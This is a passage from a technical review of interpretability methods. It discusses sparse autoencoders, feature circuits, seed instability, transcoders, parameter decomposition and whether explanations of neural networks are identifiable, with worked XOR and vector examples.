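h′ = b + Dz′ + e = h + D(z′ − z).

Intervening on a single latent with direction d moves the activation along d by the change in that latent's strength, which the encoder computes. Distributed alignment search also moves the activation along one direction, but it computes the distance by projecting the two activations onto that direction.

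Leaving out the error can change the result. Let h be (2, 1), and suppose that the only active latent has direction (1, 0) and activation 1.8, with b = 0. The dictionary reconstructs h as (1.8, 0), so the error is (0.2, 1). Setting the latent to zero gives (0.2, 1) with the error and (0, 0) without it. Leaving out the error therefore also changes the second coordinate from 1 to 0, which affects any later layer that uses it. Even if the researcher left the latent unchanged, omitting the error would change the activation from (2, 1) to (1.8, 0).

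Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that keeping the error isolates the effect of the edit but doesn't guarantee that the model would produce the edited activation on its own. Grant and colleagues measured this divergence between edited and natural activations for other kinds of intervention.

### Circuits made of latents

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) combined dictionaries with minimal pairs to study subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. They trained a dictionary for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of each layer. They treated every latent and every error term as a node in the network's computation.

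Marks and colleagues used pairs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Let m be the log probability of "are" minus the log probability of "is". They used attribution patching to estimate how much m would change if they set each node in the base run to its value from the source run. The estimates were accurate for most nodes but too low in the first MLP and the early residual stream, so the researchers averaged the gradient over ten points between the base and source activations.

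They kept the nodes with the largest effects and replaced all the others with their average values. Faithfulness compares the resulting circuit C with the full model M and with the empty circuit ∅, in which every node has its average value:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

Marks and colleagues found that a circuit built from dictionary features needed fewer than 100 nodes to reproduce most of the model's performance, whereas a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to reproduce half of it. This comparison overstates the dictionaries' advantage, because some of the nodes are error terms. Each error term is a whole vector containing everything the dictionary missed, which amounted to between 1% and 15% of the variance in the activations. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this and tested circuits without the error terms. Removing the residual-stream error terms severely disrupted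 the model, while removing those for the attention and MLP outputs did less harm.

Circuits small enough for a person to read are also less faithful. Marks and colleagues examined an 86-node circuit, with a faithfulness of 0.21, for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete". In their interpretation, some latents detect the number of the subject, others detect the phrase that separates it from the verb, and others promote singular or plural verbs. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the interpretable part of such circuits depends on a remainder that nobody has interpreted.

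### How the penalty can decide the units

Suppose a network represents colour and shape by adding two perpendicular unit vectors, so its activation for a blue square is blue + square. A dictionary with separate entries for "blue" and "square" reconstructs this exactly, with an activation of 1 for each entry, so the L1 norm is 2. A dictionary with one composite entry, (blue + square)/√2, also reconstructs it exactly, but with a single activation of √2, so the L1 norm is about 1.41.

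The error is zero in both cases, so the composite entry has the lower loss. A penalty that counts active latents gives the same ranking, because the composite entry needs one active latent instead of two. The loss does not measure how the network uses colour and shape.

Leask and colleagues use an example with three colours and three shapes. Six latents can represent the colours and shapes separately, but a dictionary with room for nine can give every combination its own latent, which is sparser. Two researchers with dictionaries of different sizes might therefore report different units for the same network.

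If a later attention head responds to blue whatever the shape, then colour is a separate variable for that head, and composite latents such as "blue square" obscure this. This holds even if "blue square" describes the data as well as "blue" and "square" do, as it may when every input has both a colour and a shape.

Patching with a minimal pair may not show whether a dictionary should have separate entries for "blue" and "square" or a composite entry for "blue square". If the base is a blue square and the source is a red square, a researcher using separate entries turns off "blue" and turns on "red", while one using composite entries turns off "blue square" and turns on "red square". Both edits add red − blue to the activation, so the network's output is the same.

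The number of latents allowed to be active can also distort the units. Suppose feature A is always present, feature B is present half the time, and the dictionary may use only one latent, the one for A. If this latent points along A, the squared error is 1 when B is present and 0 when it is absent, an average of 0.5. If it points along A + ½B, the squared error is 0.25 in both cases, so the less accurate direction gives the better reconstruction.

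Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found this effect in artificial data whose true features they knew. The data had 50 features, of which an average of 11 were present. A dictionary allowed an average of 11 latents recovered all the features. When they allowed only 5, training produced a dictionary whose latents mixed features, and it had a lower error (2.73) than a dictionary made of the true features (4.88). When they allowed 18, many latents were correct but others mixed features.

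In a smaller test, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started training from the correct dictionary but allowed slightly too few active latents, 1.8 instead of 2. Training moved the latents away from the correct dictionary, so the error did not come from a failure to find it. Latents for features that rarely occur together also gained negative components of each other's features. They suggest that a latent for French poetry could end up with a negative component for Harry Potter.

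One paper concludes that most dictionaries in common use allow too few latents to be active at once. Since nobody knows the true number for a language model, it proposes choosing the number at which inactive latents overlap least with the activations. In the paper's artificial data, this overlap was lowest at the correct number, 11. The test assumes that activations are sums of separate features, which is how the artificial data was constructed.

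### Dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. To test for completeness, they trained eight dictionaries, with 768 to 98,304 latents each, on the residual stream of GPT-2 small and moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, a method they call stitching.

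If adding a latent reduces the smaller dictionary's error, the latent contains information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error goes up, the combined dictionary represents the same information twice, and the new latent should replace an old one. Because there were too many combinations to test, the researchers classified the latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They counted a latent as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7.

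The dictionary with 1,536 latents has one for the phrase "make sure", but the closest latents in the dictionary with 768 have a similarity of only about 0.3. When the "make sure" latent was active, the smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than usual, while the larger dictionary's error was 0.29 higher. The pattern was similar on average across 657 latents with no close match in the smaller dictionary. The smaller dictionary was therefore missing information, as well as representing some things more coarsely.

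The threshold of 0.7 is quite permissive, since it corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. In the colour example, "blue square" has a similarity of 0.707 to both "blue" and "square", so it would count as a match for either. Leask and colleagues found latents in the larger dictionaries that were similar to several latents in a smaller one, and suspected that they were composites.

To test this, they trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the latents in a dictionary of 49,152. This meta-autoencoder had 2,304 entries and used about four of them for each latent. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, the language model GPT-4o-mini chose the right latent from five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

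The meta-autoencoder result is good evidence that the directions have shared structure. It is weaker evidence that the latents consist of smaller units, because the meta-autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The "Einstein" direction might also be close to the "scientist" direction simply because the two concepts are related. The meta-autoencoder is itself sparse, so its entries could be products of its own sparsity penalty. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of atomic features, although they tested only two models and no very large dictionaries. They do not claim that the meta-autoencoder's entries are the true atoms.

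### Dictionaries with different random seeds

Training a sparse dictionary starts from random weights set by a seed. If the dictionary's latents are the network's own parts, changing the seed should make little difference to them. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training TopK dictionaries with different seeds on the same activations in the same order.

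The latents of two dictionaries come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose paired them one to one to maximize average similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

Two dictionaries of about 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B with different seeds, shared only 30% of their latents. For Pythia-160M, with dictionaries of about 33,000 latents, the figure was 42%. Even when nine Pythia dictionaries were trained with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in one had no match in any of the other eight.

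Some of the unshared latents responded to a clear pattern in the text, so a single dictionary misses interpretable latents that another would have found. Overlap between dictionaries increased with longer training but decreased with dictionary size, so larger dictionaries are unlikely to solve the problem.

The method of enforcing sparsity matters too. Earlier studies had found that more than 90% of latents in GPT-2 dictionaries were shared, but they used smaller dictionaries with ReLU and an L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with that method. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured what it costs. They called a latent stable if it had a match in at least 95% of the other dictionaries and unstable if it had one in at most 5%. These are some of their results for GPT-2, with 16,384 latents in each dictionary:

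| Type of dictionary | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

With a similar number of active latents, the L1 penalty gave far more reproducible dictionaries than TopK but worse reconstruction. This reproducibility does not show that the L1 latents are correct, because the penalty could produce the same composites every time.

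### Reproducible subspaces

In their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2. The average latent had a match in about 75% of the other dictionaries. They then removed latents at random to compare how much stable and unstable ones contributed. Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so they removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Even so, removing the unstable latents harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less.

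This suggests that someone studying an important behaviour will mostly encounter stable latents. But Gerasimov and colleagues do not dismiss the unstable ones as noise, arguing that training often finds the same region of activation space with each seed and divides it differently.

An example with two dimensions shows how this could happen. If activations are spread evenly around a circle, as they roughly are for weekdays, no pair of axes describes them better than any other. One seed might produce latents along the original axes and another might produce latents rotated by 45 degrees. The individual directions would not match, but they would cover the same plane. A researcher could patch the whole plane without choosing between the axes:

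h′ = h_base + P(h_source − h_base).

Here P keeps the part of a vector that lies in the plane, and it is the same matrix whichever axes are used to calculate it. In this case the plane would be a better candidate for a unit than any latent in it.

Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data to check that autoencoders behave in this way. The data had 80 features in general directions and 20 that all lay in one plane. Dictionaries trained with different seeds recovered the first 80 almost perfectly. A typical feature from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the dictionaries, but the dictionaries found overlapping subspaces for these features.

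The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear. The unstable latents were spread over fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the main directions of the unstable latents from one seed also accounted well for the unstable latents from other seeds. But by the researchers' measure, the unstable latents still occupied 59% to 65% of the available dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500 out of 768, and two subspaces of that size must overlap. A subspace this large is also too big to be a single unit and would need to be divided into smaller ones. Gerasimov and colleagues say that their results support one explanation of instability but do not show that it accounts for every unstable latent.

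### Latents that track a property without affecting the output

A latent may respond reliably to a property of the input even if the model does not use it. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, looked for such latents in small transformers they had trained on artificial languages. One language consists of arithmetic expressions with the operator first. For example, if a three-argument operator is followed by two single digits, exactly one more expression is needed.

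Menon and colleagues found a latent that was active exactly when one more expression was needed. If the model used this latent to determine when to stop, forcing it to a high value should have made the model stop after one more expression. They set it to its maximum, to zero and to minus its maximum. The four examples they report required 4, 1, 2 and 8 expressions, and the model completed each one correctly at every setting.

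A similar result held in a simplified version of English. One latent was active only on adjectives, which must come before a noun in this language. Changing its value barely affected the mixture of words in the model's sentences or how many of the sentences were grammatical.

These experiments used the dictionary's reconstruction without adding back the error. The output did not change. If it had, leaving out the error would be a serious problem, because the omission might have caused the change. With the output unchanged, the omission makes the result more informative, since the model cannot have recovered the missing information from the error. The model could still have used other latents or recomputed the count in its second layer. The latent could then be one of several redundant sources, like one input of an OR gate.

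Menon and colleagues worked with two-layer models and warn that natural language may bring complications that their languages lack. But Jing and colleagues found something similar in Llama-3.1-8B, where removing latents that distinguished the two halves of a pair often had little more effect than removing random ones. Sparse feature circuits partly avoid this problem by selecting latents for their estimated effect on the output.

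Another solution is to train the dictionary to find latents that affect the output. Menon and colleagues added a loss term that blends the latents of two tokens from the same sequence and compares the resulting output with the same blend of the two original outputs. This gave them latents for adjectives, verbs and adverbs that changed the output as predicted, although the sentences soon became ungrammatical as the effect grew.

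The new term did not produce such latents for nouns or for the arithmetic language. The term rewards latents whose effect on the output is nearly linear, and Menon and colleagues suggest that this favours words whose possible successors do not depend on the context. The words that can follow a noun depend on whether it is a subject or an object. As with the sparsity penalty, a choice about training helped determine which units they found.

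### Useful without being canonical

Many researchers respond that a dictionary can be useful even if its latents are not the network's own parts. Paulo and Belrose describe latents as a practical way to divide up activation space, and Leask and colleagues advise trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. *Position* (2025) recommends SAEs for discovering unknowns. An incomplete list of latents that varies with the seed can still help researchers find something they had not thought to look for.

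Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to identify people's professions using data in which gender predicted profession perfectly, so the classifier learned to rely on gender. A person then inspected the latents in the classifier's circuit and removed those that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, accuracy for profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while the classifier's agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. This worked without any guarantee that the latents were atomic or unique, because it required only that removing some of them would remove most of the information about gender.

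The usefulness of SAE latents also depends on how well the alternatives work. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a test of methods for controlling which language a model writes in. Steering with the average difference between raw activations scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance, while the same approach with SAE latents scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the dictionary may not explain the whole gap.

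The pragmatic defence is reasonable for applications like the classifier. But if a dictionary is only one of several useful descriptions, a circuit of latents describes the model's computation in terms of that dictionary, and another dictionary may give a different circuit. Claiming that the model itself uses a particular latent requires further evidence, such as finding the same latent in dictionaries with other seeds and sizes and showing that it has the predicted effect.

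### Transcoders

The latents of an SAE describe what an activation contains, but not how the network computed it. A transcoder is a similar small network that learns to predict an MLP's output from its input:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² + λS(z).

Each latent now reads one direction from the input and writes another to the output. The proposed unit is therefore a small step of computation, and a researcher can trace how one latent influences another through the MLP.

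This added ability seems to come with little loss of accuracy. *DifFRACT* (2026) compared transcoders and SAEs of identical design in an image generator. At the same sparsity, the transcoders predicted the MLP's output about as well as the SAEs rebuilt it, or slightly better, in all six settings. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) used a model whose MLP outputs are, by design, sums of a few known vectors. The transcoder's error was 3.8 times lower than the SAE's, and its latents were 52.6% closer to the true vectors in average cosine similarity. The model's design matches what both methods assume, so both may do less well on an ordinary MLP.

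A transcoder can also predict an MLP's output correctly while computing it differently, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in the training data. The MLP might use x₁ while the transcoder uses x₂. Their outputs would agree on every natural input but differ if a researcher patched x₁ alone. One proposed remedy is to train the transcoder to match the MLP's derivatives as well as its outputs, since the derivative with respect to x₁ would reveal the difference.

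Researchers can replace all of a model's MLPs with transcoders and trace a circuit through them. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, one version of the resulting model matches the original exactly on a given prompt, but only because it freezes the attention patterns and adds error terms for whatever the transcoders miss. This match is therefore no evidence that the transcoders work the way the MLPs do. Transcoder latents may also differ less from neurons than they seem to, since *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many of them are "neurons in disguise".

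### Dividing the weights instead of the activations

Parameter decomposition looks for units in the network's weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues for this approach on the grounds that methods that study activations have not produced a canonical division of the network, and that the weights are a natural place to look for mechanisms if training writes them there.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) splits each weight matrix into simple parts that add up to the original:

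W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The first part measures how much of the input lies along v₁ and writes the result along u₁, so it contributes nothing when the input has no component along v₁. The method searches for a set of parts such that each input needs as few of them as possible, and it trains a function to estimate which parts an input needs. An earlier method took too much memory because each of its parts was as large as the whole network.

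The weights are the same in the base run and the source run, so copying them from one to the other would change nothing. The researcher has to remove parts of the weights instead, and can use the minimal pair to see which parts are necessary for each input.

Removing all the supposedly unnecessary parts at once is a weak test, because their effects can cancel. If one part adds 5 to a logit on some input and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, although removing either one alone would change it by 5. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies a stricter test to a language model. During training, the method searches for the most damaging combination of removals, and the remaining parts must still preserve the model's behaviour.

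Since the parts add up to the original weights, there is no error term like the one that complicates circuits of SAE latents. But the division is not unique, because if W = A + B, then W is also (A + C) + (B − C) for any matrix C. The choice between these divisions depends on the added requirements that the parts be simple and that only a few be needed for each input.

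## Whether the criteria pick out a single answer

Statisticians call a model identifiable if enough data would settle the values of its parameters. Suppose that every measurement equals a + b plus random noise with a mean of zero. More measurements give a better estimate of the sum, but a = 1 and b = 4 predict exactly the same data as a = 2 and b = 3, so no amount of data can separate a from b. A model with parameters θ is identifiable if

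P(data | θ) = P(data | θ′) for all possible data only when θ = θ′.

Méloux and colleagues apply this idea to explanations of neural networks. For them, an explanation consists of an algorithm and the place in the network where it runs. The criteria for a good explanation guarantee uniqueness if only one explanation can satisfy them. Two explanations of the same behaviour at the same level of simplification are incompatible if they propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places.

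### Two algorithms for XOR

XOR is a function of two inputs that is true when exactly one of them is true. Here are two ways to compute it:

- the "not both" algorithm: (A or B) and not (A and B)
- the "one alone" algorithm: (A and not B) or (B and not A).

| A | B | A or B | A and B | A and not B | B and not A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
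| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The algorithms always give the same output, so behaviour alone cannot show which of them a network uses, but a swap can. Let the base input be A = 1, B = 0 and the source input A = 0, B = 1. The variables of the "not both" algorithm have the same values in both runs, so copying one of them changes nothing. In the "one alone" algorithm, copying "A and not B" from the source changes it from 1 to 0. Since "B and not A" is also 0 in the base run, the output becomes 0.

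This does not guarantee that only one algorithm, in only one place, will reach a perfect interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA).

### Counting every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained multilayer perceptrons small enough that they could test candidate explanations exhaustively. Their XOR network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output.

They first imitated researchers who find a circuit and then interpret it. They deleted every possible combination of neurons and connections, each time running what was left as a separate network. If it still computed XOR perfectly, they tried to label each of its neurons with a logic gate. A label was valid if some threshold divided the neuron's activations into 0s and 1s as the gate requires. This gave 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

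They then started with an algorithm and looked for neurons that implement it, as in distributed alignment search. They tried two algorithms for XOR and found perfect matches (an IIA of 1) for both, at 159 locations in total.

A second XOR network had 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 interpretations. One of its neurons has an activation above 0.321 when both inputs are 0, between −0.003 and 0.321 when one input is 1, and below −0.003 when both are 1. With a threshold of −0.003 the neuron computes "not both", and with a threshold of 0.321 it computes "neither". Some of the ambiguity therefore comes from requiring variables to have two values. A variable that counted how many inputs are on would describe all three ranges without requiring a choice of threshold.

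The search that started from algorithms was more selective in this network. Only four of 56 formulas for XOR matched the network, including the "not both" algorithm but not the "one alone" algorithm.

These four formulas amount to only two different calculations. One formula is (A or B) and not (A and B), and another is not ((A and B) or not (A or B)). These are the same calculation with the 0s and 1s of the intermediate variables exchanged, so they match the same neurons and predict the same result for every swap. The other two formulas form a similar pair, which reduces the 12 locations to six. It is still uncertain which of two neurons stands for "A or B", and whether the network has a redundant extra step. Someone who wanted to disable "A or B" would therefore not know which neuron to change.

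The 85 circuits may also disagree less than their number suggests. The search did not require circuits to be minimal, so some may differ only in connections that hardly matter.

The criteria rarely picked out a single answer in the networks that Méloux and colleagues trained. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of locations for matching algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one location, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit figures are lower bounds because the search covered only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network.

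Changes to the training helped only in part:

- Training one network on several logic gates reduced the number of explanations, but the improvement stopped at about four gates.
- Adding noise to the inputs reduced the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but increased the average number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000.
- Training to a much lower error modestly reduced the number of matching algorithms.

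Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. They could not list all its circuits, but they found 3,209 in its last few layers alone. Each of these forms a circuit for the whole network when joined to all the earlier layers, so the whole network has at least that many.

These results are hard to extrapolate to language models, which are far larger than the networks tested but also perform many tasks at once. In the experiments, greater size increased the ambiguity, while performing more tasks reduced it. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not occur in large models, but argue that anyone who believes it doesn't should show why.

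### Any algorithm fits if the map is flexible enough

In these experiments, each variable of an algorithm had to correspond to particular neurons. Distributed alignment search is more permissive because it can rotate the activations first. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens if the alignment map, which translates activations into the algorithm's variables, can be any reversible function.

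They proved that any algorithm that solves a task will then match any network that solves it, with perfect IIA for swaps between real inputs. The theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This holds for text, because every text is a finite string of tokens.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
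4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a spare neuron in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption can fail because ReLU may make two inputs indistinguishable. But Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random initial weights almost surely satisfy it, if one ignores rounding. The third assumption can fail in language models with large vocabularies because they may be unable to rank some tokens first, although this seems to be rare.

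XOR illustrates the idea of the proof. If we number the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4, we can map the network's activation for input n to the coordinates (n, n, n). The first two coordinates stand for the algorithm's two variables, and the third is spare. Each coordinate identifies the input, so the first two determine the values of their variables.

Now take (1, 0) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and copy the second coordinate. The result is (3, 4, 3), which no input produces. The definition of the map has not yet said which activation this corresponds to, so we can choose one that gives the output we want:

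- In the "not both" algorithm, "A or B" is 1 for input 3 and "A and B" is 1 for input 4. The output should be 0, so we choose an activation for which the network answers 0.
- In the "one alone" algorithm, "A and not B" is 1 for input 3 and "B and not A" is 0 for input 4. The output should be 1, so we choose an activation for which the network answers 1.

Doing the same for every other swap makes either algorithm match perfectly. The network is identical in both cases, and the map is a lookup table of the algorithm's answers. The full proof proceeds layer by layer. There are always enough unused activations, because there are uncountably many real-valued vectors and only countably many swaps.

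Measuring how far the patched activations are from natural ones might not reveal the problem. A network usually gives the same output for two activations that are close enough together, so one could take a natural activation that already produces the desired output and patch in an unused one right beside it.

### Aligning algorithms with untrained networks

The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that training would find it. Sutter and colleagues tested whether training would find one, using three types of map: one that uses individual neurons, one that uses rotations and reflections as in distributed alignment search, and one that is a reversible neural network.

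They first repeated Geiger and colleagues' experiment on whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. With linear maps, IIA for the algorithms that compute an equality fell substantially in the third layer, but with nonlinear maps it was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex map also reached over 80% IIA in a network with random weights.

The one failure was the algorithm that stores the identity of the first object, for which IIA stayed at about 50% with all three types of map. Sutter and colleagues found signs that the information was present and suspect that their nonlinear map was too small to use it. A limited nonlinear map can therefore still fail to fit an algorithm in practice.

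They next used the John and Mary task with Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or second person mentioned. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. With a nonlinear map, the algorithm nevertheless matched randomly initialized models of every size, with an IIA of 100%. The trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models scored lower than their untrained versions.

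Sutter and colleagues repeated the test on the largest model at different stages of training. The model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA throughout. Linear maps gave nearly perfect IIA only in the fully trained model.

The theorem does not cover the untrained models, because they do not solve the task. The results for these models are in one respect more worrying than the theorem, because a researcher who looked only at the IIA would conclude that a model uses an algorithm for a task it cannot perform. The most likely explanation is that the map learned to do the task itself.

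Testing on material unlike the training examples can expose some of these maps. The maps did well on new examples of the same kind, but IIA was low when Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing. A map to a general variable for the order of the names should not depend on which names were used in training. Passing this test is not sufficient, though, because the misleading direction that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2 small also carried over to new names.

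### What a linear map rules out

Restricting the map to linear functions blocks the construction in the proof. With distributed alignment search, a researcher can choose the subspace, but the swap formula then determines the patched activation, so the researcher can't choose a convenient activation for each combination of base and source. Many algorithms will fail this test, so passing it is informative.

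Restricting the search to linear maps does not show that networks encode variables linearly. Language models seem to arrange weekdays in a circle, and other studies have found information that linear methods miss. If a network stores a variable nonlinearly, a linear search will give a low score even if the network uses it. The fall in IIA in the third layer of the equality network could mean that the variable was gone or that it was stored nonlinearly. The nonlinear map's high score does not show which, because the map may have recomputed the variable.

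Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They find it suggestive that the linear results followed the language model's progress, but say they cannot turn this intuition into a formal argument. IIA with linear maps was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even these maps may learn part of the task. Researchers had a similar debate about how complex a probe should be and never reached agreement.

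Linearity does not guarantee a single answer either. Méloux and colleagues allowed no rotations in their XOR networks and still usually found more than one location.

### When pairs determine the hidden variables

Results are more encouraging in causal representation learning, which studies how to recover the hidden variables that generated a set of observations, such as the positions and colours of the objects in a picture. Without further information, this can be impossible even in simple cases. If two hidden variables are independent and follow the same normal distribution around zero, rotating them by any angle gives two new variables with the same distribution, so the data cannot determine which pair is the original.

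Pairs of observations can remove this ambiguity. Suppose that each observation is

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂,

where z₁ and z₂ are the hidden variables and a₁ and a₂ are unknown directions. If two observations differ only in z₁, then

x′ − x = (z₁′ − z₁)a₁,

so their difference lies along a₁. Given many pairs that each change one variable, the differences fall on two lines, one for each direction. Nobody has to say which variable changed in which pair. The variables are still determined only up to order and scale, because we could exchange their names, or double a₁ and halve z₁, without changing the observations.

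Locatello and colleagues proved a nonlinear version of this result in 2020. In their setting, the two observations in a pair have the same values for some hidden variables and different values for the rest. Knowing how many variables changed is enough to recover the hidden variables, even without knowing which ones changed. This requires that the variables are independent, that the observation determines their values, and that different pairs change different variables. Because the relationship can be nonlinear, the method recovers the variables only up to their order and a one-to-one relabelling of each variable's values.

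In 2022, Brehmer and colleagues extended this to variables that affect each other. Each of their pairs shows a system before and after an intervention on one unknown variable, and they proved that the variables and the causal links between them can be recovered from such pairs. The proof requires each intervention to completely replace the normal causes of its target. Every variable must be the target in some pairs, and all other random influences must stay the same within a pair.

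Joshi and colleagues applied the approach to language models in 2025. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between the activations for paired texts instead of on the activations. They assume that the model encodes concepts linearly, and their theorem holds even when the two texts in a pair differ in several unknown concepts.

An example with three concepts shows why this can work. Suppose that some pairs change concepts 1 and 2, others 2 and 3, and others 1 and 3. The differences from each group span a plane. The plane for concepts 1 and 2 meets the plane for concepts 2 and 3 in a single line, which is the direction of concept 2. We can therefore find this direction even though no pair changes concept 2 alone. But if concepts 1 and 2 always changed together, we could find only the plane that contains both their directions.

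Language models meet some of these conditions unusually well. The same network processes both texts, and without any random influences. Other conditions are more doubtful:

- **One variable at a time.** Changing "manager" to "managers" changes the number of the subject, but probably also the model's expectation of a plural verb. If the two always change together, no set of texts can separate them. A researcher could try to change one of them inside the network, but would first need to know where it is.
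- **Recoverable values.** If a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, the activation may not determine all their values. This matters less for well-matched pairs, because the theorem for differences concerns only the concepts that vary between the texts.
- **Linearity.** The result for language models assumes it, so it cannot resolve the dilemma that Sutter and colleagues describe.

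These theorems recover variables that explain how the activations differ, but interpretability researchers also want to know whether later layers use those variables. The theorems do not show this, so a researcher would still have to patch the variables. Méloux and colleagues point out that one can view the search for explanations of a network as the same kind of identification problem, and caution that a unique answer may then require strong and possibly unrealistic constraints.

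### Accepting more than one explanation

One response is to accept several explanations if they are useful. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate with either Lagrangians or Hamiltonians. The two describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results. For a neural network, an explanation might be good enough if it predicts the model's behaviour or lets someone change that behaviour reliably.

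This is reasonable when the explanations make the same predictions about everything the user intends to do, as with the two forms of the "not both" algorithm, with 0 and 1 exchanged. But the "not both" and "one alone" algorithms predict different results for a swap. Someone who plans to edit the network has to know which of them is right, even though both predict its normal behaviour perfectly.

### Adding criteria

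Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, propose choosing between explanations by standards from the philosophy of science. They begin with a real case in which two groups of researchers gave contradictory but apparently valid explanations of the same model. Their standards include how well an explanation fits existing data, how well it predicts new data, how simple it is, and how well it connects separate observations.

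The idea of favouring simple explanations is familiar, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that there are several ways to measure simplicity and that they may rank explanations differently. One can count the entities in an explanation, measure the length of its description, or find the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Even counting depends on what counts as an entity, as the XOR algorithms show:

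| What to count | "Not both" | "One alone" |
|---|---|---|
| AND, OR and NOT gates | 4 | 5 |
| AND and OR gates only | 3 | 3 |
| Types of gate, if "and not" is a single gate | 3 | 2 |

The "not both" algorithm is simpler by the first count, the two algorithms are equal by the second, and "one alone" is simpler by the third. A neural network has no separate NOT gates because a negative weight can do the same job. Its structure therefore gives no obvious reason to prefer the first count.

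The simplest explanation may also be wrong. A preference for simplicity would favour a formula without the redundant step that Méloux and colleagues found in one of their networks, but a trained network may contain redundant steps. GPT-2 small, for example, has backup heads for copying names. Méloux and colleagues report that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in their experiments. They also doubt that one additional node is reason enough to reject an entirely different explanation.

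Another of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standards is that a good explanation should be hard to vary. They define this with the score

log P(data | E) − k(E),

where E is the explanation and k(E) its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would improve this score. This penalises explanations that need special exceptions to fit the data. However, it compares an explanation only with similar ones, so two very different explanations can both pass.

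Predicting new data seems the most useful of these standards here, because it can rule out explanations that meet the existing criteria. It would count against the nonlinear maps that failed on new names. It cannot distinguish between explanations that make the same predictions, but we may not need to choose between those.

### Treating equivalent explanations as one

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this definition, the two forms of the "not both" algorithm are one interpretation, and their many locations are different implementations of it.

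Nobody can list every implementation of an algorithm in a large model, so Sun and Toneva use an approximate test. They create variants of a model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. They then check whether the model's activations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of another model, where "closer" means easier to match with a linear transformation. They do this n times starting from each model. If the variant is closer in s of the 2n comparisons, the score is

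1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the two models are indistinguishable, the variant should be closer about half the time, so s is about n and the score is about 1. If the variant is always closer, s is 2n and the score is 0.
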